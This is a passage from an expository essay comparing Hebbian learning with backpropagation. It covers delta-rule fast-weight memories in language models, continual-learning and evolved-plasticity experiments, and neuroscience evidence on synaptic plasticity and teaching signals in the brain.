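The model updates the matrix with the clamped Hebbian rule, using the key as the input and the value as the target. To recall something, it multiplies the matrix by the query. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) compares this method to the associative memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972.

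The weights in the memory matrix are called fast weights because they change with every word. The model also has slow weights, which turn each word into a key, a value and a query. Backpropagation trains the slow weights to reduce the error in predicting the next word, and they stay fixed while the trained model processes text.

A fixed-size memory becomes crowded as the text gets longer. It also handles updates poorly, because adding a new value doesn't remove the old one. Suppose the model stores 5 and then 2 under the same key, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The Hebbian weights are (3, 4) after the first step and (4.2, 5.6) after the second. The key now retrieves 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 5.6 = 7, the sum of the two values.

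The delta rule first subtracts what the memory already returns:

change in weight = β × key entry × (value − recalled value)

Here β, which ranges from 0 to 1, scales the correction. With β at 1, the first step again gives (3, 4). At the second step the recalled value is 5, so the difference is −3 and the weights become (1.2, 1.6), which return 2. If β were ½ at the second step, the memory would return 3.5. The slow weights determine β for each word, so the model can learn when to overwrite a memory.

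Similar keys still interfere with one another. Suppose an empty memory stores 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8) and then 4 under the key (1, 0):

| Rule | Recalled with (0.6, 0.8), correct value 2 | Recalled with (1, 0), correct value 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 4.40 | 5.20 |
| Delta, full correction | 3.68 | 4.00 |

The delta rule gets the latest association exactly right and disturbs the earlier one less. Repeated passes would correct both associations, but a model that reads a text once makes only one pass.

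*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) shows that the delta rule takes one gradient step on the squared recall error, ½ × (value − recalled value)². Linear attention also follows a gradient, but according to *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), its loss is minus the product of the recalled value and the correct one. This loss keeps falling as the recalled value grows past the correct one, which is why the example returned 7. *Gated Delta Networks* argues that delta-rule models should therefore recall associations within a text better than Mamba2, which uses the simpler loss.

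Imanol Schlag and colleagues introduced the delta rule into linear attention in 2021 with DeltaNet. A later design, Gated DeltaNet, also shrinks the whole memory before each correction, by a factor that depends on the current word. If the factor is 0.9 each time, an association that no other word disturbs falls to 12% of its strength after 20 words. This clears space, but as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, it weakens useful associations along with useless ones. Kimi Delta Attention, from 2025, forgets more selectively by using a separate factor for each entry of the key instead of one for the whole memory, as *KDA+* (2026) describes.

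*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, brings this line of work closer to the assembly calculus. It presents a language-model architecture as a link between transformers and models of the brain, and one of its authors credits Papadimitriou as the direct inspiration. Here too, Hebbian changes provide memory while the model reads, and backpropagation trains the slow weights.

The slow weights make the memory useful for language. To answer a question about Paris after reading about both Paris and London, a model needs keys that distinguish the two cities and a query that matches the key for Paris. With random slow weights, the Hebbian rule would still store every association, but the keys would not reflect which distinctions matter for predicting the next word. Backpropagation finds those distinctions by propagating prediction errors back through the memory to the slow weights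 that produce the keys, values and queries.

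## Learning from few examples and without forgetting

A Hebbian memory inside a language model stores an association in one step, while backpropagation needs many examples to train the surrounding weights. This contrast suggests that Hebbian learning in general has three possible advantages: fewer passes through the data, fewer labels and less forgetting. A method can have one of these without the others. For example, a network that learns in a single pass may still need a label for every image.

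### Fewer passes through the data

Lagani, Falchi and colleagues, in *Comparing the Performance of Hebbian against Backpropagation Learning using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network with five layers and a readout in several ways. One Hebbian version extracted principal components with a nonlinear form of Sanger's rule, and another let only the winning neuron learn. A variational autoencoder, which learns by backpropagation to compress images and reconstruct them, served as a second method without labels. Linear readouts on each layer gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

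| Layer | Backpropagation with labels | Hebbian, principal components | Hebbian, winner only | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 65.9% | 64.4% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 64.4% | 59.7% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 61.2% | 48.6% | 29.6% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 61.1% | 46.9% | 27.0% |

The Hebbian layers typically settled well before the 20 passes allowed for every method, but from the second layer up they settled on less useful features. They probably led in the first layer because backpropagation shapes that layer to serve the layers above it rather than a readout placed directly on top. In *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with Competitive Hebbian Learning Approaches*, by the same group, softer competition raised the fifth layer's score from 46.9% to 52.3%.

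Lagani and colleagues report that Hebbian learning needed one pass where backpropagation needed 12, but the Hebbian test involved training fewer layers. Backpropagation took 12 passes to train all six layers from scratch. The group then replaced the top layers of that trained network and retrained only those with Hebbian learning. A new Hebbian readout reached 84.6% after one pass, and replacing the last hidden layer as well gave 82.5% at best. A fair test would have used backpropagation to retrain the same one or two layers.

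The readout's speed has a simple explanation. Each class has one output neuron, which learns by

change in weight = η × target × (input − weight)

The target is 1 for images of the neuron's own class and 0 for all others, so the weights move toward the class average. One pass through the data is enough to estimate this average, which classifies well because backpropagation has already separated the classes in the layers below.

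*Is Bio-Inspired Learning Better than Backprop?* (Gupta, Modi and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger advantage. It compared backpropagation with five alternatives, including Hebbian learning, feedback alignment and predictive coding. When trained on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for 20 passes, the Hebbian network was 20 percentage points more accurate than the backpropagation network. It converged within about five passes, while backpropagation took about 100. Backpropagation caught up with the best alternative only with all the images and all 100 passes.

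However, the backpropagation network used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the usual default for its optimiser. Gupta and colleagues chose this rate by a search, but a rate that works well over 100 passes may be much too low for 20. They also left out standard aids such as dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training. The Hebbian network had whitened images and a readout whose weights were calculated directly rather than step by step. Lagani's group reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with 12 passes of backpropagation, though in a different network, so the 100 passes are better evidence about these settings than about backpropagation itself.

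Few passes also don't mean few examples. SoftHebb's single pass through CIFAR-10 still contains 50,000 images.

### Fewer labels

Purely Hebbian layers can learn from unlabelled images, which are often plentiful when labels are expensive. *Biologically-inspired Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation for Biomedical Imaging* (2024) applies Hebbian training to a large set of unlabelled medical images and supervised training to a small labelled set. Any other unsupervised method has the same advantage, so the relevant comparison is with backpropagation without labels.

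The autoencoder is such a rival, and the Hebbian principal components beat it by 34 points at the fifth layer. But the autoencoder is a weak rival, because details that matter for reconstructing an image may not matter for classifying it. Neither Lagani's group nor Gupta's tested modern self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, which outscored SoftHebb on STL-10, though with a deeper network.

The two studies also provide little evidence about how many labels a Hebbian network needs. Lagani's readouts used the labels of all 40,000 training images. Gupta's group removed images and labels together, so the Hebbian layers had no extra unlabelled images to learn from. With a fifth of the data, four of the five alternatives still beat backpropagation, by up to five points. One likely reason is that backpropagation overfitted more. On CIFAR-100, its training accuracy was about 60 points above its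 test accuracy, while the gap was between 6 and 22 points for Hebbian learning and three of the other methods. Hidden layers that never receive the labels can't memorise them. But the comparison left out dropout, which is designed to reduce overfitting.

### Why new learning erases old knowledge

In all these experiments, the network received images of every class throughout training. If the classes arrive one after another, a network trained by gradient descent usually loses the ability to recognize the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

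A neuron with two weights shows why. In task A, the input (1, 1) has a target of 2, and in task B, (1, 0) has a target of −1. Starting from zero, the delta rule learns task A with weights of (1, 1). Training on task B then changes only the first weight, which falls to −1. The neuron now gets task B right, but its output for task A has dropped from 2 to 0. Weights of (−1, 3) would solve both tasks, but the rule doesn't find them because the error on task B contains no information about task A.

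Researchers often measure forgetting on MNIST by training a network on two digits at a time, in five stages. In *Context Channel Capacity*, Cheng (2026) found that ordinary gradient descent ended with 18.7% accuracy over all ten digits. A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20%.

Hebbian rules that keep their weights bounded lose old content too. The winner-only rule changes each weight by η × output × (input − weight), which can be rearranged as

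new weight = (1 − η × output) × old weight + η × output × input

If η × output is 0.05, each new input shrinks the contribution of earlier inputs to the weights by 5%. After 50 more inputs, 8% of an early contribution remains. Competition gives some protection, because a neuron tuned to the digit 0 keeps its weights as long as other digits activate other neurons more strongly. A Hopfield network without weight decay avoids this gradual fading, but once it stores too many patterns, crosstalk makes both old and new ones impossible to recall.

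Cheng argues that forgetting is inevitable for any rule. If a network keeps nothing from a task except its weights, later unrelated tasks can't add information about it and can only preserve or destroy what the weights already hold. The reasoning about information is correct, but loss is unavoidable only if the tasks together need more information than the weights can store. Cheng's network had about 235,000 weights, which is ample for learning ten digits together. The collapse to 18.7% therefore comes from how gradient descent uses the weights, not from a lack of capacity.

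### Frozen neurons, sparse activity and the rule itself

*Hebbian Continual Representation Learning* (Morawiecki, Krutsylo and colleagues, 2022) describes a Hebbian network designed to resist forgetting. Only the most active neuron in its single wide layer moves its weights toward the current image. After learning each class, the supervised version freezes all its neurons and adds a new group for the next class. The network predicts the class whose group has the highest total activity.

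After learning all ten classes in sequence, the network scored 93.3% on MNIST and 40.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.0% and 15.6% for ordinary gradient descent. Most of this advantage comes from freezing neurons, which protects them from later learning whatever rule trained them. EfficientPackNet, a gradient-trained method that also reserves weights for each task, reached 99.4% on MNIST. The network's CIFAR-10 score is no better than that of a readout on raw pixels.

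Morawiecki and colleagues also tested an unsupervised version, which receives no signal when one class ends and the next begins. When a neuron's weights nearly match an image, this version freezes the neuron and adds a new one. Only the most active neurons contribute to the representation, which makes it sparse. The researchers removed these components in turn and used two measures. Cluster accuracy shows whether images of the same class form distinct groups. Neighbour error is the share of test images misclassified by a vote among their ten nearest training images. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the task is to name the alphabet.

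| Used with the Hebbian rule | MNIST cluster accuracy | MNIST neighbour error | Omniglot neighbour error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, new neurons, sparse activity | 63.1% | 6.5% | 71.6% |
| Freezing, sparse activity | 29.0% | 8.8% | 82.0% |
| Sparse activity | 48.6% | 8.0% | 79.8% |
| Freezing, new neurons | 35.6% | 6.1% | 71.9% |
| Nothing | 32.2% | 6.8% | 60.2% |

Freezing without adding neurons was worse than not freezing, because the network ran out of neurons that could still learn. Sparse activity made the MNIST clusters much cleaner but did not reduce the neighbour error. Measured by neighbour error, the rule alone did almost as well as the full method on MNIST and clearly better on Omniglot. This contradicts the paper's summary that removing components makes both the clusters and the neighbour error worse.

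No version in the table lacks the Hebbian rule, so the experiment can't show what the rule contributes. Cheng ran the missing control on a different network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, 80 of them active at a time. After the five stages of MNIST, it scored 80.9% with weights learned by an Oja-type rule and 82.0% with random weights that never changed. Hebbian learning added nothing here, though random features do well on MNIST anyway.

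Sparse activity prevents interference only if different tasks use different neurons. In the hidden layers of Cheng's network, however, more than 60% of the neurons that were active in either of two tasks were active in both. Limiting which weights change may matter more than the rule that changes them. Barari and Kim (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, found that sparse updates reduced interference in a system that uses neither Hebbian learning nor gradients.

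The clearest evidence that a Hebbian rule forgets when nothing protects its weights comes from *Incremental learning for audio classification with Hebbian Deep Neural Networks* (Casciotti, De Santis and colleagues, April 2026). They trained a SoftHebb network on 30 classes of everyday sounds, then on four more sets of five classes. Each set had its own readout, which stayed fixed after training on that set, and each sound was classified with the readout for its set. Accuracy on the first 30 classes still fell from about 60% to 37%. Because their readout was fixed, the loss must have come from changes in the Hebbian features beneath it.

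With a protection scheme, accuracy on those classes fell only to 58%. The scheme is supposed to slow learning in the filters that were most active on earlier tasks and speed it up in the rest. But the settings in the paper multiply the most active filters' updates by 0.9 and the other filters' by 0.15, so learning slows in both groups, and it slows more in the less active one. The benefit may come from changing the features less. Casciotti and colleagues did not test a network whose features stayed frozen after the first task, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

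Some claims about forgetting also rest on a weaker standard. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (2026) counts an old association as retained if its connections are still stronger than at the start, even when the output has switched to a newer association. These stronger connections might make relearning easier, but they don't mean the network can still give the old answer.

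### Complementary fast and slow learning

In the two-weight example, the delta rule finds the shared solution if the tasks alternate. From (−1, 1), a full correction on task A gives (0, 2), and one on task B then gives (−1, 2). The next round ends at (−1, 2.5), and further rounds approach (−1, 3). But in life, old experiences rarely recur in a convenient order, so a learner needs some way to store them for later practice.

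James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain divides this work between two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus can learn from a single experience, and it stores individual events as sparse patterns that overlap little. It then replays these events to the cortex, mixed with new ones. The cortex learns slowly, in small steps, which lets it find what many experiences have in common. Larger steps would fit it to the latest event at the expense of earlier ones. The brain would need both systems because the cortex would miss anything that happened only once if it had no hippocampus to replay it, and the hippocampus would not learn much about the structure that events share.

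Replay also works in machines. When Cheng kept some examples from earlier digits and mixed them with the new ones, accuracy after the five stages rose from 18.7% to 85.9%. The slow learner in this experiment used gradient descent. A Hebbian rule suits the fast store because it can record a pattern in one step, while the slow system has to reconcile many examples and benefits from error correction. Language models with Hebbian memories also have fast and slow weights, but nothing passes from the fast weights to the slow ones while the model processes text.

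### Evolving the learning rules

Slow learning can also shape the rule by which the fast weights change. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved a separate rule for every connection:

change in weight = η × (A × input × output + B × input + C × output + D)

Only the first term in brackets is Hebbian. Each connection has its own values of η, A, B, C and D, so a walking robot with 12,288 connections required 61,440 evolved values.

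1. Make 500 slightly different copies of the current set of numbers.
2. Give each copy a simulated four-legged robot with random weights. The rules change the weights at every step while the robot tries to walk.
3. Measure how far each robot gets in 1,000 steps.
4. Shift the numbers toward the copies that went furthest, and repeat.

The robot receives no reward or error signal during its life, only sensory input. Evolution used an intact body and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested a damaged left front leg, and compared the Hebbian networks with networks whose fixed weights had evolved in the same way. These are the average distances for the best networks from one evolutionary run:

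| Body | Evolved Hebbian rules | Evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged, not used in evolution | 452 | 68 |

The fixed weights were better on familiar bodies but nearly useless on the new one. The Hebbian networks could still make it walk, though their results varied widely. Najarro and Risi also stopped the weight changes partway through a robot's lifetime and found that 30 to 80 steps were enough to turn random weights into good ones.

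The starting weights are random, so the knowledge of how to walk must be in the evolved numbers. When random values replaced the evolved ones, the weights showed no organised pattern. Evolution used a teaching signal, the distance walked, which the robot did not receive. The result shows that Hebbian-type changes can carry out a good procedure for adapting, but evolution had to find that procedure first.

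Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks...*, moved such rules from simulation to a real six-legged robot with 18 joints. The best Hebbian controller walked at about 7 centimetres per second. Controllers with fixed weights barely moved, including one with a built-in short-term memory that had done slightly better in simulation.

It is less certain whether these networks learn during their lives. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, found that some networks' weights oscillated in time with the robot's steps. When the researchers paused the weight changes, the robot could no longer move. In those networks, the changing weights generate the walking rhythm instead of storing something learned. With slower updates based on averaged activity, the weights could settle, and pausing the changes then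 had little effect.

Dittrich and colleagues also repeated the damage test with a stronger baseline, a network trained with PPO, which is a standard gradient-based method for learning from rewards. PPO did significantly better on the bodies used in training, but the Hebbian networks did better when an unfamiliar rear leg was damaged. All the Hebbian networks in this test had oscillating weights, so their robustness may not come from learning about the damage.

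### Hebbian weights with a learned switch

Gradient descent can do the work of evolution. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, used it to train the fixed weights of a network that also has fast Hebbian weights. The fast weights start at zero for each new problem and then change by

new weight = decay × old weight + η × m × input × output

The signal m switches learning on and off. A small control network computes m from the main network's activity and from feedback on whether the last answer was right.

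In one task, the network had to work out the order of eight unfamiliar items from 20 comparisons between neighbours, such as A with B, and then compare items it had never seen together, such as B with D. In another, it had to infer which items belonged to the same group. The researchers also presented the two tasks in succession and tested both at the end. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on every test.

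| Method | Order alone | Order, then grouping: order | Order, then grouping: grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian with two learned switches | 98.6% | 87.7% | 77.2% |
| Hebbian with one learned switch | 90.4% | 70.0% | 56.7% |
| Best Hebbian rule without a switch | 87.8% | 71.6% | 51.9% |
| MAML | 69.7% | 54.5% | 51.8% |

MAML uses gradient descent to find starting weights from which a few more gradient steps should solve a new problem. The Hebbian networks outperformed it on the ordering task even without a switch, so fast Hebbian changes can be more effective than fast gradient steps when slow training has prepared the network for them. Remembering one task while learning another depended more on the control signals, and a single switch was not enough. Slow training had included both tasks in succession, so this kind of problem was not entirely new to the networks.

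Levine and colleagues simplified the network until they could follow how it solved the ordering task. The fast weights store each item's rank as a number, and the network compares two items by subtracting one number from the other. The Hebbian changes record where these particular items belong in the order, while the method of ranking and comparing items comes from the fixed weights, which gradient descent found over many earlier problems.

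## What the comparison shows about brains and kinds of intelligence

In AutoHebb and the walking robots, fast Hebbian changes worked because a slower process had prepared the network for them. Brains may work similarly, with evolution as the slower process. That depends on which rules real synapses follow and what information reaches them.

### Synapses that detect coincidence

Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo discovered long-term potentiation in anaesthetised rabbits. They sent test pulses through a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus and measured the response of the neurons there. After a few seconds of rapid stimulation, the same test pulse produced a larger response, sometimes for hours.

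This showed that use strengthens synapses, but Hebb's postulate also requires the receiving neuron to be active. Later experiments controlled that neuron's voltage and found that, at many synapses, strengthening requires activity in both neurons. This is because the NMDA receptor, a protein in the receiving neuron's membrane, admits calcium only if the sending neuron has released the chemical glutamate and the receiving neuron's voltage is already high. The calcium starts the changes that strengthen the synapse, so the receptor in effect multiplies the two neurons' activities.

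Spike timing matters too. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of cultured rat neurons fire one after the other, 60 times at one-second intervals. Synapses strengthened if the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakened if the order was reversed. Modellers often describe the strengthening as

change in weight = A × e^(−gap/τ)

where A is the largest possible change and τ is about 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the largest change, and a gap of 100 milliseconds gives less than 1%.

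For such a rule to work, the synapse has to register that the receiving neuron fired. It can because each spike also travels back from the cell body into the dendrites, the branches that receive the neuron's inputs. Neuroscientists call this a backpropagating action potential, but it is unrelated to the backpropagation algorithm because it carries the neuron's own output, not an error. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* (2026) describes these signals as unreliable. They can shrink during a burst of spikes, and their size at the same spot can vary from one trial to the next. Synapses far from the cell body may therefore often not receive the signal that the neuron fired, which is one of the two factors in Hebb's product.

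Both kinds of plasticity fit a purely Hebbian account, but neither experiment could have revealed a teaching signal, because the experimenters controlled the activity directly and the neurons had no task to succeed or fail at.

### One-shot learning in the hippocampus

Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place, and they can form within a single lap of a track. Jeffrey Magee's group recorded from individual neurons while mice ran on a treadmill. Occasionally a neuron produced a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in its dendrites, and it often fired near the same place on later laps. The researchers could also create a place cell by injecting current to trigger plateaus at a location they chose.

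According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, in behavioural-timescale plasticity one plateau can strengthen inputs that were active within seconds before or after it. Spike timing can't explain this, because with τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of one second would leave e^(−50) of the largest change, which is practically zero. Behavioural-timescale plasticity also doesn't require the two neurons to fire together.

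The change depends on a fading trace of the input multiplied by the plateau. This resembles clamping, because something other than the inputs being learned determines when the neuron responds. It differs from what Hebb described because those inputs need not have helped to fire the cell. The review calls the plateau an apparent "instructive signal" and notes that it occurs in particular circumstances, such as exploring a new environment. But a signal to associate the current inputs with this neuron is much simpler than a gradient, because it doesn't have to indicate how a change in the neuron would affect an error elsewhere in the brain.

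Researchers have studied error signals for longer in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Purkinje cells, the output neurons of its outer layer, each receive many weak inputs and one strong one, the climbing fibre. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a proposed rule that is close to learning from reward and noise. Under this rule, a synapse weakens only if its activity coincides with a spontaneous perturbation and the climbing fibre then signals an error. According to the review, existing data on eye movements do not support this rule.

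### Two rules in one neuron

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice for two weeks as the mice learned to press a lever after a tone to get water. One fluorescent sensor showed when glutamate reached a synapse, and another showed calcium activity in the receiving neuron (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). The researchers could therefore compare each synapse's input with the neuron's output and see which synapses later grew stronger.

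| Dendrites | Synapses strengthened when their input coincided with | Effect of suppressing the neuron's firing |
|---|---|---|
| Basal, near the cell body | The neuron's own firing | Less strengthening |
| Apical, reaching toward the brain's surface | Activity at nearby synapses | No effect on strengthening |

Dolan reports that the basal synapses stopped strengthening when the neuron could not fire. The study's abstract, reprinted in the Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), states only that their strengthening diminished.

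The basal rule is Hebbian, but the apical rule is not, because it is local but depends on neighbouring inputs rather than on the receiving neuron's output. A possible mechanism is a local electrical event in a stretch of dendrite less than 30 micrometres long. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* explains that such events can produce lasting changes without any spike travelling back from the cell body, though it is still uncertain whether they occur in every type of cortical neuron in living animals.

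Koplow and colleagues showed that weight decay can make error-driven learning look Hebbian. That explanation is less natural here because their argument applies once the weights have settled, whereas most of the strengthening in the mice happened in the first days of training. But the mouse study does not rule out a teaching signal. Apical dendrites receive much of the feedback from other brain areas, so the neighbouring activity that predicts strengthening could include information about success or error. A decisive test would need to vary the error while holding the activity fixed, which the mouse study did not do.

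The evidence doesn't fully support Komiyama's claim, in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, that the discovery "fundamentally changes" how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The study identified conditions under which synapses strengthen, but not how the brain ensures that the strengthened synapses are the ones that improve performance. It also covered only one type of neuron in one region. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) reports a different pattern in the auditory cortex. After mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it increased in the outermost apical branches but not in the basal dendrites.

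### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite roles

Finding an error signal for a single neuron is difficult because researchers rarely know whether that neuron should become more or less active. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues got around this by designing the task themselves.

1. The researchers picked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected their activity to a visual display through a brain-computer interface.
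2. Activity in some of these neurons moved the display toward a reward. Activity in the others moved it away.
3. The mouse saw the display and received sugar when it succeeded. Within a week, it had learned to activate the first group while keeping the second quiet.
4. Each day, a microscope recorded activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies, so the researchers could separate signals arriving at the dendrites from the neurons' own output.

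The dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals as the mice learned. When the researchers interfered with the dendrites to block these signals, the mice failed to learn.

A purely Hebbian account doesn't predict this result. Neither does a single reward broadcast to the whole network, because it would reach both groups with the same sign. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The blocking experiment adds causal evidence, although inhibiting dendrites may also disrupt other things that learning needs.

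The experiment still does not show that the cortex can pass errors down through several layers of hidden neurons, as backpropagation does. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, which made them output neurons for this task, and the simpler delta rule already gives each output neuron its own error. The experiment also measured activity, not the strength of synapses, so it does not show how the signals change the weights.

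However, the task required the brain to learn which neurons should receive which signal, whereas the delta rule is given this routing in advance. Evolution cannot have prepared a feedback route for a connection that the researchers had just invented, so the brain had to find one, much as Liao and colleagues' circuit learns its own feedback connections.

### If brains are Hebbian, are Hebbian rules enough?

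Supporters of Hebbian learning often start from the fact that brains exist:

1. Brains are intelligent.
2. Brains learn by changing synapses according to Hebbian rules.
3. Therefore Hebbian rules are enough for intelligence.

The second premise is true of some synapses, but the argument holds only if it is true of all the learning that intelligence depends on. The apical synapses in Wright's study, the place cells, and the neurons in Francioni's experiment all show that brains also use other information.

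These other signals also come from neurons, whose synapses may be Hebbian, so a plateau or an error signal may only be the activity of one Hebbian circuit arriving at another. Contrastive Hebbian learning uses only Hebbian and anti-Hebbian steps at each synapse, and it approximates the gradient because feedback carries the target to the hidden neurons. A brain could work like this with Hebbian synapses everywhere. That would show that Hebbian synapses are enough in a suitable circuit, but not that correlation is enough without a teaching signal.

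The argument also leaves out what evolution contributes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits. If a brain has 100 trillion connections, that comes to one bit for every 17,000 connections, even if the whole genome described only the brain. So evolution can't set the connections one by one, but it can specify types of neuron, the regions they connect, what counts as a reward and the learning rules themselves. Najarro and Risi's robots show how much this can matter, since their Hebbian rules were useless until evolution had tuned them.

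Even if brains learn without backpropagation, that is no evidence that backpropagation can't produce human-level AI. The forum post *Brains and backprop* reasoned otherwise. It argued that if brains do without backpropagation and still outperform deep learning, with less energy and fewer examples, then human-level AI probably requires a deep conceptual advance. The premise that brains outperform deep learning has also become much weaker since then.

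### Must an intelligent network approximate a gradient?

A second argument starts from what learning has to accomplish:

1. Complex skills need hidden neurons that respond to features suited to the task.
2. To acquire such features, a network has to work out how changes in its hidden connections affect success.
3. In a large network, only something close to the gradient can provide this information efficiently.
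4. Therefore any intelligent network must approximate a gradient.

Lillicrap and colleagues, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, apply this reasoning to the brain. They suggest that evolution would favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" for the brain's trillions of synapses (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*).

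Evolution produced every intelligent animal without computing a gradient, which is a counterexample to the conclusion that only gradient-based learning can produce intelligence. Selection moves populations toward higher fitness on average, so one could loosely describe it as following a gradient, but no part of the process calculates one.

But the third premise is about efficiency, so evolution does not refute it. When Raman and O'Leary's method tries random changes to all the weights at once, its average alignment with steepest descent falls with the square root of the number of connections. For 100 trillion connections, it would be about 0.00000008. Evolution avoids this problem by searching over genomes, which are far smaller, and it has had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. An animal that must learn a skill in a week can't search this way, so the brain that evolution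 produced learns by some faster method.

Teaching the intermediate steps of a task can also reduce the learner's need for credit assignment. Kim and Suzuki's transformer learned parity easily when training supplied the answer to every intermediate step. Human teachers break skills into steps too, so a child who learns long division from worked examples does not have to discover the procedure from grades on final answers. But the child still needs representations of numbers and symbols that make each step easy, and someone had to invent the procedure.

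The conclusion also needs to limit what counts as approximating a gradient. Shoji and colleagues proved that any sufficiently small update that lowers the loss is gradient descent under some measure of distance. If every such update counts, the conclusion is true of almost any successful learner and tells us little about how brains work. A more useful conclusion is that a large network can't efficiently learn new hidden features for arbitrary tasks unless its hidden neurons receive information about the task. Many methods besides backpropagation could provide that information, and Francioni's result suggests that the cortex has at least one of them.

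### Hinton's case that backpropagation is the better algorithm

Both arguments treat the brain as the standard to meet. Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation widely known in 1986, came to doubt this in 2023. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, which Digital Scholarship excerpts, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The largest chatbots have about a trillion connections, and a human brain has about 100 trillion.
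2. A chatbot nevertheless knows far more than any one person.
3. Therefore chatbots probably have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

He made the same comparison at a Center for Brains, Minds and Machines panel in October 2023, saying of AI systems, "They can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" (transcript in CBMM, 2023). He said they were probably "a better form of intelligence," but one that could not have evolved because it needs so much energy. He had thought for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed that.

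This is consistent with the 2020 paper. Brains might approximate the gradient, but less accurately than a computer, which can send exact errors through exact copies of the forward weights.

The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak because a chatbot has also had far more to learn from. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) himself notes that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A system with a thousand times as much experience as a brain and a hundredth of the connections has 100,000 times as much experience per connection. It would hold more knowledge per connection even if its algorithm learned less from each example.

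Brains face nearly the reverse problem. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person has around 40,000 connections for every second of experience. With so many connections and so little experience, a brain is under little pressure to pack knowledge tightly. A good algorithm for it might spread each memory over many connections to learn it quickly, which would leave little knowledge in each connection.

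Hinton's comparison is good evidence that backpropagation can compress an enormous amount of experience into limited space, but much weaker evidence that it learns more from each experience. Absorbing that much experience is still an achievement, since more data would not help a Hopfield network that has reached its capacity.

Researchers used to compare a university student with a network that started from nothing, which made brains look far more efficient with data. A language model that has already learned a great deal can pick up a new task from a few examples, and Hinton told the panel that the gap between it and a student is much smaller. Both rely on what they already knew. This partly answers Yoshua Bengio's 2021 claim in Quanta Magazine that brains "generalize and learn better and faster" than the best AI systems. But it compares only the last stage of learning. The model was first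 trained on far more text than any student reads, whereas the student inherited a brain from evolution, and nobody has a convincing way to convert one kind of preparation into the other.

Some of the advantages Hinton describes come from digital hardware, not backpropagation. Thousands of identical copies of a model can train on different data and then average their weight changes. Copies of a Hebbian network on digital computers could do the same, since Hebbian changes can be averaged as easily as gradient steps. Brains can't do this, whatever their learning rule, because no two brains have matching connections. Hinton separately claims in his abstract that backpropagation itself scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

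### Do architecture, data and objective matter more than the rule?

A fourth argument makes the choice of rule look unimportant:

1. Networks trained by the same rule can differ enormously in ability. Backpropagation trains both digit classifiers and the leading language models.
2. Networks trained by different rules can reach nearly the same result. On ImageNet, equilibrium propagation came within one percentage point of backpropagation.
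3. Therefore intelligence depends mainly on architecture, data and objective, and different rules can produce the same intelligence.

Other speakers on Hinton's panel gave this view some support. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. He said that a few years earlier he might have argued that AI would need experience of the physical world to form abstract concepts, but a huge supply of human writing turned out to offer another way. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, pointed to growing evidence that artificial networks and brains form more similar representations than one might have expected. That evidence has to be treated carefully because researchers dispute how similar artificial networks are to the visual cortex.

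Architecture can also supply functions that a network would otherwise have to learn. *Local processors* (2026) reports that a single dendritic branch in the human cortex can compute exclusive-or, which a network of simple artificial neurons needs a hidden layer to do. One biological neuron may therefore be closer to a small network than to a single weighted sum. But something must still select the right two inputs for the branch out of thousands.

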